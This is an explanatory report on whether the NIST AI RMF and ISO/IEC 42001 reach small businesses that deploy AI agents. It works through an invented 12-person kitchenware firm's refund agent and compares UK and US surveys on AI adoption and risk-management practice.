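# Whether AI risk management frameworks reach the small operators who deploy AI agents

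## The frameworks, the small firms and what counts as reach

AI risk management frameworks set out how an organisation can find, judge and limit the harm its AI systems might do. Two are common reference points. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that develops measurements and standards, published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard against which organisations can be certified, in December 2023. AI companies also publish guidance. NIST and ISO both offer their documents to organisations of every size. Whether the guidance reaches a small business that deploys an AI agent is hard to settle, partly because "reach" can mean several things.

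### Agents, deployers and small operators

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software towards a goal, without a person approving every step. A chatbot that handles complaints is an agent if it looks up the order, refunds the customer and sends the reply itself. It is not an agent if it only drafts a reply for a member of staff to read and send. Staff can fix a bad draft in a minute, but an agent will have paid a mistaken refund before anyone looks at it.

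A provider, or vendor, is a company that develops or sells a model, agent or platform, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its own work. The official documents separate these roles less clearly. In NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), deployment covers tasks such as piloting a system, checking that it works with older software and keeping it within the law, while vendors count as "third-party entities" whose technology "may be complex or opaque". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) groups deployers with developers and testers as "AI producers" and lists "AI customers" separately. A firm that buys an agent and switches it on looks like a customer, but once it has connected the agent to its payment account and written the agent's instructions, it looks rather like a deployer too. This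 ambiguity has some practical importance because a firm's role can determine which of the ISO/IEC requirements apply to it.

A small operator is a sole trader or a business with fewer than 250 staff that deploys an AI agent. UK surveys split such businesses into micro (1 to 9 staff), small (10 to 49) and medium (50 to 249), and EU surveys also use 250 as the limit. Other surveys use different limits, and one on AI governance sets the limit for "small" at 500. A company of 400 people may well employ a lawyer and a security team, so a finding about it is weak evidence about a shop with a dozen staff. NIST gives no number, and the ISO/IEC definition of an organisation includes sole traders.

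This section uses an invented firm to help judge the frameworks. The firm sells kitchenware online and has 12 people: the owner, a bookkeeper, two people who answer customer email, and eight who pack, ship and photograph the products. Nobody has "risk", "legal" or "IT" in their job title. A managed service provider, an outside company paid to run a firm's IT or security, looks after the computers. The owner has just bought an agent that reads customer email, issues refunds and updates the accounts.

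### What the NIST framework asks of 12 people

NIST divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The functions contain 19 categories and 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome that a well-run organisation would have reached. NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist". Users can pick the subcategories that suit their resources, and NIST expects most users to start with Govern, then Map, then Measure or Manage.

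The Govern function covers who is responsible for what. Among other things, NIST asks an organisation to keep an inventory of its AI systems, record who is responsible for their risks, and have a policy on risks from outside suppliers. A bank would set up a committee for this, but the kitchenware firm needs only a page, which the owner can write in an afternoon. It would say that the firm has one agent, name the vendor, and state that the senior of the two people on customer email runs it and that nobody may connect another AI tool to the inbox or the accounts without asking the owner. NIST also asks executive leadership to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, which is already the case in a firm with one owner, whether or not it is written down.

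The Map function involves finding out what the system will do in this particular setting, what harm its mistakes would cause, and whether to go ahead at all. Here the staff have the relevant knowledge. The two people on email know which complaints are routine and which come from customers trying to take advantage. The bookkeeper knows what a double refund costs and how long it takes to correct an entry in the wrong month. Somebody should also notice that the agent reads messages from strangers, who could write one meant to steer it (an attack called prompt injection). NIST then asks for a defined process of human oversight, and the obvious one is a rule that a person must approve any refund above a certain sum. NIST "does not prescribe risk tolerance", so the owner has to choose the sum, say £50, with no record of the agent's errors to base it on because the agent hasn't started yet.

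Testing falls under Measure, and NIST wants it done before a system goes live and regularly afterwards. The firm could run last month's email through the agent with payments switched off and compare the results with what the staff did. After launch, the bookkeeper could match each week's refunds against orders. NIST also wants people to be able to report problems and appeal against outcomes, which for this firm means a line in the agent's emails telling customers how to reach a human. It also asks for assessors who were not the system's front-line developers. Here the email lead sets up the agent and the bookkeeper checks it, which is about as much independence as a firm of 12 people can provide.

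Manage covers what happens when the checks reveal a problem. Its most concrete item is a way to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves, with somebody assigned to do it. At the firm, two people should know how to switch the agent off and how to cut its access to the payment account, because switching it off may depend on the vendor's website working. The firm also has to decide whether the managed service provider may take these steps outside business hours. Once the agent is off, the email team goes back to answering emails by hand, the bookkeeper logs what went wrong, and the owner tells the affected customers and decides whether to turn the agent on again.

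All of that draws on fewer than 20 of the 72 subcategories, and it falls on three or four people who have other jobs. Much of the rest is work the firm cannot do. For example, NIST calls for explaining and validating the AI model, which only the vendor can do properly, and for assessing the environmental impact of training it, which only the vendor knows much about. NIST recognises a version of this problem, noting that the developer may measure risk differently from the deployer and may not disclose how. It also grants that small and medium-sized organisations "may face different challenges than large organizations", depending on their capabilities and resources, and it leaves them to choose what to apply.

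That freedom is sensible for a document meant to serve both a hospital chain and a kitchenware firm, but it means that "using the AI RMF" can describe very different amounts of work. The kitchenware firm, having adopted three subcategories, and a bank that had worked through all 72 could both truthfully report that they use the framework.

### Two hundred more actions

In July 2024 NIST added a companion document for generative AI, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework: Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024). It describes 12 risks and attaches suggested actions to the subcategories of the original framework. Several of these risks apply to the refund agent. One is "confabulation", NIST's word for confidently stated false content, such as a returns policy the firm has never had. Another, on the value chain, concerns third-party components whose origin and quality the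 buyer can't trace.

Some of the actions NIST suggests would be worth an owner's time, such as keeping a list of approved AI providers, preparing and rehearsing an incident plan for third-party AI, and signing vendor contracts that settle who is liable and require the vendor to report serious incidents. Others are meant for a very different kind of organisation. One example is a plan to test, before developing a highly capable model, whether it could misuse information about chemical or biological weapons. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces New Guidance, Tools* describes "just over 200 actions that developers can take". The profile itself is intended for a wider audience that includes deployers, but according to the profile, actions for developers may not be relevant to them, and each organisation has to work out which ones apply. The kitchenware firm would therefore have to start by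 reading some 35 pages of tables and discarding most of them.

The profile also reflects the priorities of its time. NIST's working group concentrated on governance, testing before deployment, incident disclosure and the provenance of content (how to tell where a text or image came from), and many of the profile's actions concern provenance. Provenance matters little to a firm whose software can move money. Dhiman (2026) compares the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's AI Act in *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* and concludes that all three address agentic systems only partially. That seems right, though a spending limit, a weekly check and an off switch are good advice for an agent even if the text doesn't mention agents.

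NIST is revising the base document, according to the online edition of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Little of what the kitchenware firm would do depends on those passages. But the subcategory on who oversees an AI system, which matters a great deal for agents, sits under the category on workforce diversity, so NIST may at least move it.

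### ISO/IEC 42001 and the certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for a management system, ISO's term for the policies, objectives and processes an organisation uses to run part of its affairs. ISO (2023) describes it as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". It uses a cycle of planning, doing, checking and correcting that companies may know from older standards on quality and information security. ISO sells the 51-page document for 225 Swiss francs, while the NIST documents are free. A European edition, CEN's *Information technology* (2026), appeared in May 2026 and is also for organisations of any size.

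To conform, the kitchenware firm would first write down which of its activities the system covers. The owner, who counts as "top management" under the standard, would issue an AI policy and assign roles. The firm would then assess its AI risks and decide how to treat each one. A separate impact assessment would cover what the agent could do to individuals, groups and society, including a customer wrongly refused a refund, even if the refusal saves the firm money.

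Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, meaning measures that maintain or change a risk, under nine objectives. According to RiskProfs' trade guide *ISO 42001 Annex A Controls List*, nine of them concern the life cycle of AI systems and five concern data, but only three concern the use of AI systems. A firm that only buys its AI can leave some controls out, but it must justify every inclusion and exclusion in a "statement of applicability". Any organisation seeking certification must implement the main clauses, however, as Davies notes in *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*.

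An internal audit then checks the system against the firm's own criteria and those of the standard. The auditor has to be independent, and the bookkeeper helps run the agent, so the firm would probably pay an outsider, which the standard allows. The owner then reviews the results. To certify the firm, an accredited body sends its own auditors. Certification is voluntary and typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit every year, as Dhiman explains.

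The two frameworks overlap substantially. For example, in a table matching one to the other, NIST pairs its subcategory on third-party risk with the ISO/IEC guidance on allocating responsibilities. The owner's one-page policy would be a start on both. The frameworks differ most in what an outsider can verify. Nobody certifies use of the AI RMF, so a customer of the kitchenware firm has to take the firm's word that it follows the framework. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that auditors found a working management system within the scope the firm chose. It is weaker evidence about the £50 limit or whether the limit works.

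A vendor playbook is an AI company's guide to building, configuring or supervising agents. It comes with no certificate, but it may be the only guidance the owner sees while setting up the agent.

### Four steps of reach

Guidance can reach a firm at four stages: people there may have heard of it (awareness), somebody may apply it (use), the firm may do something differently (changed practice), and harm may become less likely or less severe (reduced risk). A firm can get to any of these stages without going through the earlier ones.

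| Step | At the 12-person firm | How it can happen without the step before |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The owner has heard of the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 | This is the first step |
| Use | Somebody applies the document to the refund agent | The managed service provider works through a template based on the AI RMF, and nobody at the firm knows where it came from |
| Changed practice | Refunds above £50 wait for a person | The vendor ships the agent with that limit as a default, a setting that applies unless the user changes it |
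| Reduced risk | Wrong refunds become rarer or smaller | The vendor repairs a flaw in the agent overnight, and the firm carries on as before |

Firms can also stall on any step. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, write that organisations may know a framework and "produce framework-shaped artifacts" while failing to change what they can see, decide or prevent. They separate governance activity, such as policies, reviews and dashboards, from governance value, which appears when the activity helps an organisation notice and correct problems. They treat risk reduction as a further judgement, which requires a mechanism linking the governance action to a lower likelihood or impact. Their evidence comes from language models playing managers at a lender, so it supports the distinction better than it supports any claim about how real staff behave.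 The distinction still applies easily to a small firm. If the owner writes her page and files it, she has used the AI RMF without necessarily gaining any governance value. If the bookkeeper finds a run of odd refunds but has no authority to stop the agent, the weekly check does little to help the firm correct the problem.

The standards bodies are cautious about whether their frameworks work in practice. When NIST released the AI RMF, it left evaluations of the framework's effectiveness to its own future work and encouraged users to check periodically whether the framework had improved their ability to manage risk. The definition of a control in ISO/IEC 42001 includes a note that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, a £50 limit won't stop a fraudster who repeatedly asks for £49.

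A control that has no connection with any framework is hard to classify. Suppose the owner sets the £50 limit herself because she once had an employee who was too generous with refunds. The firm is as safe as if she had taken the idea from NIST, which is all that matters to someone worried about harm from agents. But for someone asking whether the guidance works, counting the limit as reach would overstate the framework's effect, because the limit would exist even if NIST had never published anything. A vendor's default is an intermediate case. If the vendor's engineers took it from the AI RMF, the guidance did reach the firm, but the owner can't see that and a survey of owners won't detect it.

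So the same firm can look different depending on what a researcher counts. The owner says she hasn't heard of the AI RMF, and a search of certificate registers doesn't find the firm, but the agent's settings include a spending limit that is switched on. To learn whether the limit saved the firm any money, a researcher would have to compare the refund records with what would have happened without it.

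## How many small firms use AI agents

In early 2025, about one in a hundred UK firms with five or more staff had an AI agent. The share has almost certainly grown since. Agents are harder to count than AI use in general. In official surveys, about a quarter of US employers and about a third of UK firms now use AI. Unofficial survey estimates of general use range from a fifth of firms to nearly nine-tenths.

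### The UK count of agents

The one-in-a-hundred figure comes from *AI Adoption Research*, a survey commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Between February and May 2025, interviewers telephoned firms from a commercial database, asked for the person in charge of technology, and completed 3,500 interviews. Some form of AI was in use, including in pilots, at 16% of firms. The share was 14% among micro firms (here, those with 5 to 9 staff), 23% among mid-sized firms and 36% among large ones. Of the firms using AI, 7% said they had "agentic AI", which is 1.1% of all firms (7% of 16%).

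In early tests of DSIT's survey, firms that didn't use AI felt the survey wasn't for them when the introduction mentioned AI, so the interviewers began talking about advances in technology instead. A survey that opens with AI will tend to lose non-users and overstate the rate of AI use. DSIT also interviewed extra firms in sectors likely to use AI, such as finance, and then gave their answers less weight so that the totals matched the business population. But only 9% of the 38,983 businesses called gave an interview. Weighting can correct for differences in size and sector between the firms that took part and those that didn't, but not for differences in their owners' willingness to talk about technology.

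Only 59 of the firms interviewed had agents, but that is enough for a rough headline figure. If sampling error is the only error, between 5% and 9% of firms that use AI have agents, or roughly 0.8% to 1.4% of all firms.

Some of those 59 firms were probably counting older automation software as agentic AI. DSIT defines agentic AI as systems that perform tasks and make decisions autonomously towards set goals, which is close to the usual meaning. But its examples are autonomous vehicles and robotic process automation, which is software that repeats a fixed series of clicks and keystrokes. A firm that has used such software for years to copy invoices from one program to another could truthfully answer yes. 13% of the agent users said they had had the technology for over two years, so they had it by early 2023, when few firms could have bought an agent built on a language model.

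Other firms may have had an agent but answered no. DSIT's researchers held 100 longer follow-up interviews, in which few people knew the term "agentic AI" and hardly anyone could explain it. One micro retailer described using AI to answer emails on the firm's behalf, and said the AI's mistakes caused problems with refunds. If the AI sends those replies itself, it is an agent, but the owner could easily have reported it to the interviewer as text generation.

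Most of the 59 firms (65%) had bought their agent ready-made. Another 12% had built one or adapted existing software, 10% had paid an outside company to develop one, and 13% didn't know. With so few firms, the 65% could be off by 12 percentage points either way, and the 12% amounts to about seven firms. It is still believable that buying was the most common route, because it was also the most common for every other kind of AI in the survey. Someone at another micro retailer explained in a follow-up interview, "We're just not technically smart enough to try and create our own." Micro and small firms also tended to adopt AI by trial and error, while larger ones more often worked out the expected return first. The typical small operator is therefore probably like the kitchenware firm, using an agent that someone else designed, with the vendor's defaults already in place.

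### AI use since 2025

*Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026) is a second wave of the UK survey and covers 3,503 businesses interviewed between January and April 2026. The share using AI had doubled to 32%, according to Ingham's *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (2026). If the share of AI users with agents was still 7%, a little over 2% of all firms would have had one.

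That figure is probably too low. In the 2025 survey, 69% of the firms with agents were still piloting them or had started within the past year, so the number of such firms was rising quickly. Firms' plans are a poor guide to how much it rose. In 2025 only 5% of firms said they planned to adopt AI at any point, but the adoption rate rose by 16 points over the following year.

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from DSIT and the Home Office, found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, compared with 39% of medium businesses and 45% of large ones. The survey covered 2,112 randomly sampled businesses by telephone and online between August and December 2025, and excluded sole traders and businesses with no IT. The person with most responsibility for cyber security answered for each business.

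The Office for National Statistics (ONS) received responses from far more firms, with 38,637 in June 2026 and a response rate of 26.7%. Its *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports that AI was used by 28% of businesses with up to 9 staff, 35% of those with 10 or more, and 49% of those with 250 or more. In late 2023, around 12% of businesses with 10 or more staff used AI. Of the businesses that size using AI in the 2026 report, only 10% said they used it extensively.

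Neither of these surveys separates agents from other AI. The ONS gives firms a list of technologies, such as large language models, visual content creation and robotics. A firm that uses an agent to handle refunds would presumably choose large language models, and so would a firm that drafts adverts with a chatbot. The ONS is exploring ways to measure "agentic workflows".

The US Census Bureau asks employers whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. Its *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives a rate of 17% to 20% between December 2025 and May 2026, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 staff. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's chart of the Census data, shows a later rise to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026.

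Among small US firms, the rate of AI use varies little with size. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to the time of writing. The rate was 23.3% for firms with 1 to 4 staff, 21.1% for 5 to 9, 22.1% for 10 to 19 and 23.8% for 20 to 49, compared with 40.7% for firms with 250 or more. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, according to a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). A survey that excludes these firms, as DSIT's does, may therefore miss a very large group that uses AI about as much as firms with 5 to 9 staff.

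The Census question has long listed "virtual agents" as an example of AI. On 19 October 2026, after an executive order, the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead, noting that this was formerly called AI. The new examples include "virtual SI agents for customer service", which is the kind of product the kitchenware firm bought. But the owner still gives a single answer covering all AI, and it is too early to know whether the new name will change how people respond.

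### Why one survey finds 18% and another 78%

Census data showed 18% of US firms using AI at the end of 2025. The Survey of Business Uncertainty, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs among senior business leaders, put the figure at 78% in November 2025. The main difference Allen points to between the two is arithmetical.

The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, while the 78% is the share of workers employed at such firms. If nine firms have 10 staff each and don't use AI, and a tenth has 210 staff and does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 70% of the workers (210 out of 300) are at a firm that does. US employment is similarly concentrated, with firms of 250 or more staff making up 0.9% of firms and 56.2% of employment. These firms are also the heaviest users of AI.

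Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap is probably this difference in what the surveys count, along with the different mix of firms they sample. It can't explain the whole gap, and it may explain less than half. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the Census rate at 18% when every firm counts once and 32% when each firm counts in proportion to its staff. Weighting by staff therefore closes 14 of the 60 points. The other 46 must come mostly from what the surveys asked, whom they asked and who chose to reply.

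Survey wording can greatly change the reported rate of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so an owner who used it for marketing or bookkeeping could reasonably answer no. The Bureau then changed the phrase to "any of its business functions", and the reported rate among manufacturers more than doubled. Ramp, which sells company payment cards and expense software, had complained for nearly a year that the old question was too narrow. The jump suggests Ramp was right, as it argues in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The new question may still miss light use. Allen suggests that respondents may think it means more than an occasional chatbot query, and an owner who last used AI a month ago should answer no.

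Survey results also depend on who answers. A chief executive may know about projects that the person filling in a Census form does not, and around 10% of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses AI. But executives may feel some pressure to say that it does. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. Over two-thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. A survey with a low threshold for "use" and one with a high threshold could therefore report different figures for these firms and both be accurate.

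Commercial surveys give very different results even when they use almost the same words. Intuit, the maker of QuickBooks accounting software, found that 88% of the British small businesses it surveyed use AI regularly, according to Business Quarter's *British SMEs overtake US AI adoption* (2026). *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* reports that only 21% did in a May 2026 poll of decision-makers at small and medium-sized UK firms by the research company Strand Partners. A few months' growth can't explain a difference that large. Strand Partners balanced its sample by region, size and sector, and its result is much closer to the official figures, so the 88% is probably a poor estimate for British small firms in general.

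Payment records avoid the problems of self-reporting but have others. In *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026), JPMorganChase tracked the bank accounts of 4.6 million small US businesses and found that 17.7% had paid for an AI service by December 2025. The bank notes that this is almost the same as the Census rate, but the match is partly coincidence because the two rates measure different things. The Census Bureau counts employers that used AI in a two-week period, while the bank counts any firm that has ever paid for it, even if the firm has since cancelled. Most firms in the bank's data also have no employees. Among employers alone, its figure is 26.1%.

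The rate is much higher in Ramp's spending data. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2026) reports from these data that more than half of all businesses paid for AI in September 2026. But the data cover only Ramp's customers, who have already chosen to run their spending through new software, so they don't support a claim about all businesses.

| Source | Period | Who or what it covers | What counts as use | Result |
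|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT | Feb to May 2025 | 3,500 UK firms with 5 or more staff | Uses or is piloting an AI technology | 16%; agents about 1% |
| DSIT and Home Office | Aug to Dec 2025 | 2,112 UK businesses, no sole traders | Has adopted some AI tools | 21% |
| ONS | June 2026 | 38,637 UK businesses | Uses a technology on a list | 28% with 0 to 9 staff; 35% with 10 or more |
| Bonney and colleagues | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 | About 117,000 US employers | Used AI in a business function in the last two weeks | 18% |
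| Allen, on the Atlanta Fed survey | Nov 2025 | Senior leaders at US firms | Firm has adopted AI | 78% of workers are at such firms |
| JPMorganChase | To Dec 2025 | Bank accounts of small US businesses | Has ever paid for an AI service | 17.7% |
| *Digital and AI adoption among UK SMEs* | May 2026 | Decision-makers at UK small and medium firms | Uses AI regularly | 21% |

The ONS and Census figures by size band are the best starting point for the share of small firms using AI. They count each firm once, come from large samples, and define "use" fairly narrowly. Allen also prefers the Census survey for the share of US businesses that have adopted AI, and treats the 78% as an upper bound on the share of workers with access to it. The bank data best show how fast paid use is spreading, and they cover people who work alone.

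The 2025 DSIT figure shows that agents were rare, but it can't support much finer analysis. At a rate of 1%, a survey of 2,000 firms would find about 20 with an agent, and perhaps only a handful in any one sector. When a survey reports how "AI users" manage risk, most respondents may use only chatbots.

### Agents that the surveys miss

Staff may use AI that the owner doesn't know about. DSIT acknowledges that its survey can't detect this, because interviewers spoke only to the person in charge of technology. The ONS found that 55% of workers use AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with 10 or more staff use it. Hidden use explains at most part of that gap, because many of those workers are at large firms that report using AI.

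According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms use AI in a business function, and workers use it for their tasks in 23%. Those 23% employ 41% of workers. But a separate household survey that Allen cites found that 41% of the workforce uses generative AI at work. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses it. The two surveys cover slightly different workers, but the mismatch is more likely because some employers don't know that their staff use AI.

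Allen doubts that unapproved use still explains much of the disagreement between surveys, because executives themselves now report such high rates of use. That may be true of AI as a whole, but the argument is weaker for agents, since an owner can know that the email team uses a chatbot without knowing that somebody has connected it to the inbox.

A firm can also get an agent through software it already has. Suppose the kitchenware firm's help-desk package adds a feature that closes routine complaints by itself, and an employee switches it on. The owner might tell an interviewer that the firm has no agents, and the bank would see the same monthly payment as before. JPMorganChase's count excludes AI features within other applications. It also excludes free tools, which the ONS found to be among the most common routes to AI in retail. Payment data can also overstate agent use. In 2025, 63%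 of the small businesses paying for AI spent $40 a month or less, about the price of a basic chatbot subscription, and some of those subscriptions may include agent features that the firm has never used.

Sole traders are the largest gap in the surveys. DSIT's survey covers only firms with at least five staff, the cyber security survey excludes sole traders, and the Census Bureau's covers only businesses with employees. The ONS includes businesses with no employees but groups them with firms of up to nine. JPMorganChase reports them separately and found that 15.3% had paid for AI by the end of 2025. It is not known how many of those had an agent.

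## Surveys and certificate counts on AI risk management in small firms

About 7% of UK businesses, or roughly 100,000, say they have security practices for AI, according to figures from DSIT and the Home Office. The number of organisations worldwide with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is probably in the hundreds. Nearly all the AI risk management that small firms report is therefore uncertified, and the evidence for it is mostly self-reported. Evidence on whether small firms know the frameworks is even more limited. The most direct figure comes from about a hundred people, many of whom already read AI newsletters.

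### Awareness of the frameworks

Between February and May 2025, the AI newsletter publisher Gradient Flow ran an online survey on AI governance (the roles, rules and checks an organisation applies to its AI). Of the 351 respondents, 32% worked at organisations with 500 staff or fewer, which Gradient Flow classes as small. These organisations reported 14% familiarity with "most major standards". Across organisations of all sizes, 30% reported familiarity with the NIST AI RMF.

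The 14% could mean that 14% of small organisations knew most of the standards, or that most of the standards were each familiar to 14% of small organisations. The question also seems to have been about training, since Gradient Flow describes the same results as areas of education within development teams. The owner of the kitchenware firm, which has no development team, might therefore answer no even after reading all of the AI RMF, while a software company that once held a talk on it might answer yes.

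The sample is also small. Gradient Flow excluded 35 respondents whose organisations had no active interest in generative AI, which leaves about 100 from small organisations. With a random sample of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 21%. Excluding those 35 probably also raised the result, because their organisations had the least reason to learn about AI standards.

Interviews in the UK also suggest low awareness, but they don't give a percentage. Firms told DSIT in spring 2025 that clearer regulation and industry standards would help them adopt AI, though ISO/IEC 42001 had been on sale for more than a year. Later that year, someone at a large travel and tourism business told interviewers for the cyber security breaches survey that the government "needs to establish a standard [AI] framework". Perhaps this person knew about the NIST framework and wanted a British one,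 or one with legal force. But if the existing documents haven't met a large company's needs, they are unlikely to be well known in a shop with a dozen staff.

### Policies, playbooks and monitoring

More small organisations in Gradient Flow's survey had written an AI policy or plan than knew the standards. Just over half had a policy on how staff may use AI, and about a third had an incident playbook, a plan for when an AI system goes wrong.

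| Reported by respondents to Gradient Flow | Up to 500 staff | 501 to 5,000 staff | Over 5,000 staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI use policy | 55% | 81% | 77% |
| Process for following new rules and standards | 51% | 70% | 72% |
| Annual staff training on AI | 41% | 79% | 59% |
| Role or office for AI governance | 36% | 64% | 62% |
| AI incident playbook | 36% | 62% | 51% |

If the 14% is even roughly right, most of the small organisations with a policy wrote it without knowing much about the frameworks. This is plausible, because an AI policy can be as simple as an owner telling staff never to paste customer details into a chatbot, which she could think of without NIST's guidance. Such a policy, like a refund limit she sets on her own judgement, is weak evidence that the frameworks reached the firm.

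Most of the questions in the table allowed only a yes or a no, and Gradient Flow warns that the answers don't measure quality. It adds, on anecdotal evidence, that very few organisations with an incident playbook have a thorough one. The form of a question can also greatly affect the answers. When Gradient Flow asked whether organisations trained staff every year in safe development and use of AI, 65% said yes, but only 22% reported "regular AI literacy training" when it was listed among several governance practices. Among technical leaders, the share fell from 62% to 8%. The two descriptions differ slightly in meaning, but that can hardly explain such a large drop. Respondents may have been quick to say yes when asked directly about something their employer ought to be doing.

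Gradient Flow gives two shares for small organisations that monitor their live AI systems, 9% in its key findings and 29% in its conclusion. Either is compatible with the overall share of 48%. If 9% is correct, about two-thirds of the larger organisations monitor their systems, and if 29% is correct, a little under six in ten do. One figure might cover all small organisations and the other only those with a system in live use, but Gradient Flow doesn't explain the difference. Under either figure, less than a third of the small organisations reported monitoring.

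The 48% is odd, because only 30% of organisations had put generative AI into live use. Some of the 48% were presumably monitoring older kinds of AI, such as fraud detection, and others may have been describing a plan.

### Who answers a governance survey

Gradient Flow recruited respondents through its own newsletter, industry partners, online advertising and the newsletter of Pacific AI, an AI governance company that also sponsored the survey. The recruitment and, to a lesser extent, the sponsorship weaken the results as evidence about ordinary small firms.

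Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 small firms have an AI policy. People at these firms are more likely to subscribe to an AI newsletter and to enjoy answering questions about governance, so suppose 10% of them respond to a survey, compared with 2% of people at firms without a policy. The survey would then get 20 responses from firms with a policy and 16 from firms without. It would put the share of small firms with a policy at 56%, almost exactly Gradient Flow's result, although the true share is 20%. These response rates are invented, but nobody knows the real ones, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would have the same bias.

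A sponsor that works in AI governance benefits when a survey finds that governance is poor. Gradient Flow publishes a statement of editorial independence, and there is no sign that Pacific AI changed any numbers. A sponsor's interests are more likely to affect the choice of questions and headlines, and one of the key findings is headed "Small Company Vulnerability". So the recruitment probably makes small firms look better governed than they are, while the presentation stresses how far behind they are. Vendors' surveys tend to have both problems, because a vendor's mailing list is the cheapest source of respondents and its marketing department wants findings it can publicize.

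The respondents also differ from small operators in their industries and how they use AI. Technology was the most common industry, at 17%, and about 36% of the small organisations both developed and deployed AI. A software company with 300 staff that builds its own models faces different decisions from a retailer that has switched on a refund agent. For firms with fewer than 250 staff, the 14% and the 55% are probably closer to upper limits than to estimates. Comparing small and large organisations is somewhat safer, because Gradient Flow recruited both in the same way.

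### Security practices at UK businesses

DSIT and the Home Office added questions about AI to their 2025/2026 cyber security survey. Because they sampled businesses at random, their results are better evidence about ordinary firms. They found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of that group, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to. Since 24% of 31% is 7.4%, about one UK business in 14 had such practices in late 2025. That is roughly 100,000 businesses, based on the population of about 1.4 million implied by the survey's estimates.

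The 24% figure probably understates the rate among firms that already use AI. A third of the group had not finished adopting any AI, and a firm that is only considering it has little reason to have security practices for it yet. But the rate among users can't be much higher than 35%. Firms with these practices make up 7.4% of all businesses and AI users make up 21%, so even if every firm with practices already used AI, about two-thirds of users would have none.

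These figures cover businesses of all sizes, but they are weighted to reflect that most UK businesses are small. For example, 36% of all businesses have a formal cyber security policy, which is much closer to the figure for micro businesses (31%) than for large ones (89%). The 24% is therefore likely to be a fair guide to small firms, if anything slightly high.

A yes is harder to interpret, because it could refer to anything from a ban on pasting customer data into a chatbot to a full risk assessment. The question was also about cyber security, so respondents may have left out some useful precautions. For example, the owner of the kitchenware firm might see her £50 refund limit as a way to control costs and answer that she has no security practices for AI. Still, respondents probably knew what their firms do, since they were most often the chief executive, another senior manager or the owner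 in micro businesses, and the office manager in small businesses.

The 38% with plans may not all carry them out. Cyber security risk assessments are comparable work, and the share of small businesses that had done one fell from 48% to 41% over the previous year, even though the advice to do them was still in place.

Most firms with an agent bought it ready-made, so their most important check may be the one they make on the supplier. Such checks are rare for software of any kind. Only 12% of micro businesses and 22% of small ones had formally reviewed the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers, and 38% of businesses said security was not a major concern when buying software because they buy from established companies. That shortcut is reasonable for a word processor but less so for an agent, because a well-known vendor can keep its own systems secure and still sell a product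 that has no refund limit by default.

### Human checking of AI outputs

Far more firms report checking AI outputs than report having a written policy. DSIT asked 700 UK businesses that use AI how much human input or checking they applied to its outputs or decisions. Significant checking was reported by 67% and some checking by 17%, which together make DSIT's headline figure of 84%. Another 10% reported a little, and 2% reported none. Among both micro and large businesses, 87% reported at least some checking, compared with 77% of mid-sized ones.

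In DSIT's follow-up interviews, most firms said that a person always reviewed the outputs, but the reviewer was usually whoever had used the AI. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT for a blog post reads it before publishing it. Only a few firms had a set procedure, usually a checklist. Some did no checking at all, typically because they rarely used AI or thought the task was too simple to need checking.

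So the 84% mostly reflects people reading drafts. That is a safeguard, and a micro firm may be good at it because the person who reads the draft also knows the customer. But an agent goes beyond drafting, so nobody reads its work before it takes effect unless the firm or the vendor builds in a pause. A few firms had a similar check for machinery. In construction, for example, most AI-powered machines had settings that required a person to authorise their actions.

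DSIT's results can't show how many firms check their agents. Only 7% of the firms using AI had an agent, and half of all the firms used more than one type of AI but gave a single answer about checking that covered all of them. A firm that reads every chatbot draft carefully but lets its agent run unchecked could truthfully report significant checking.

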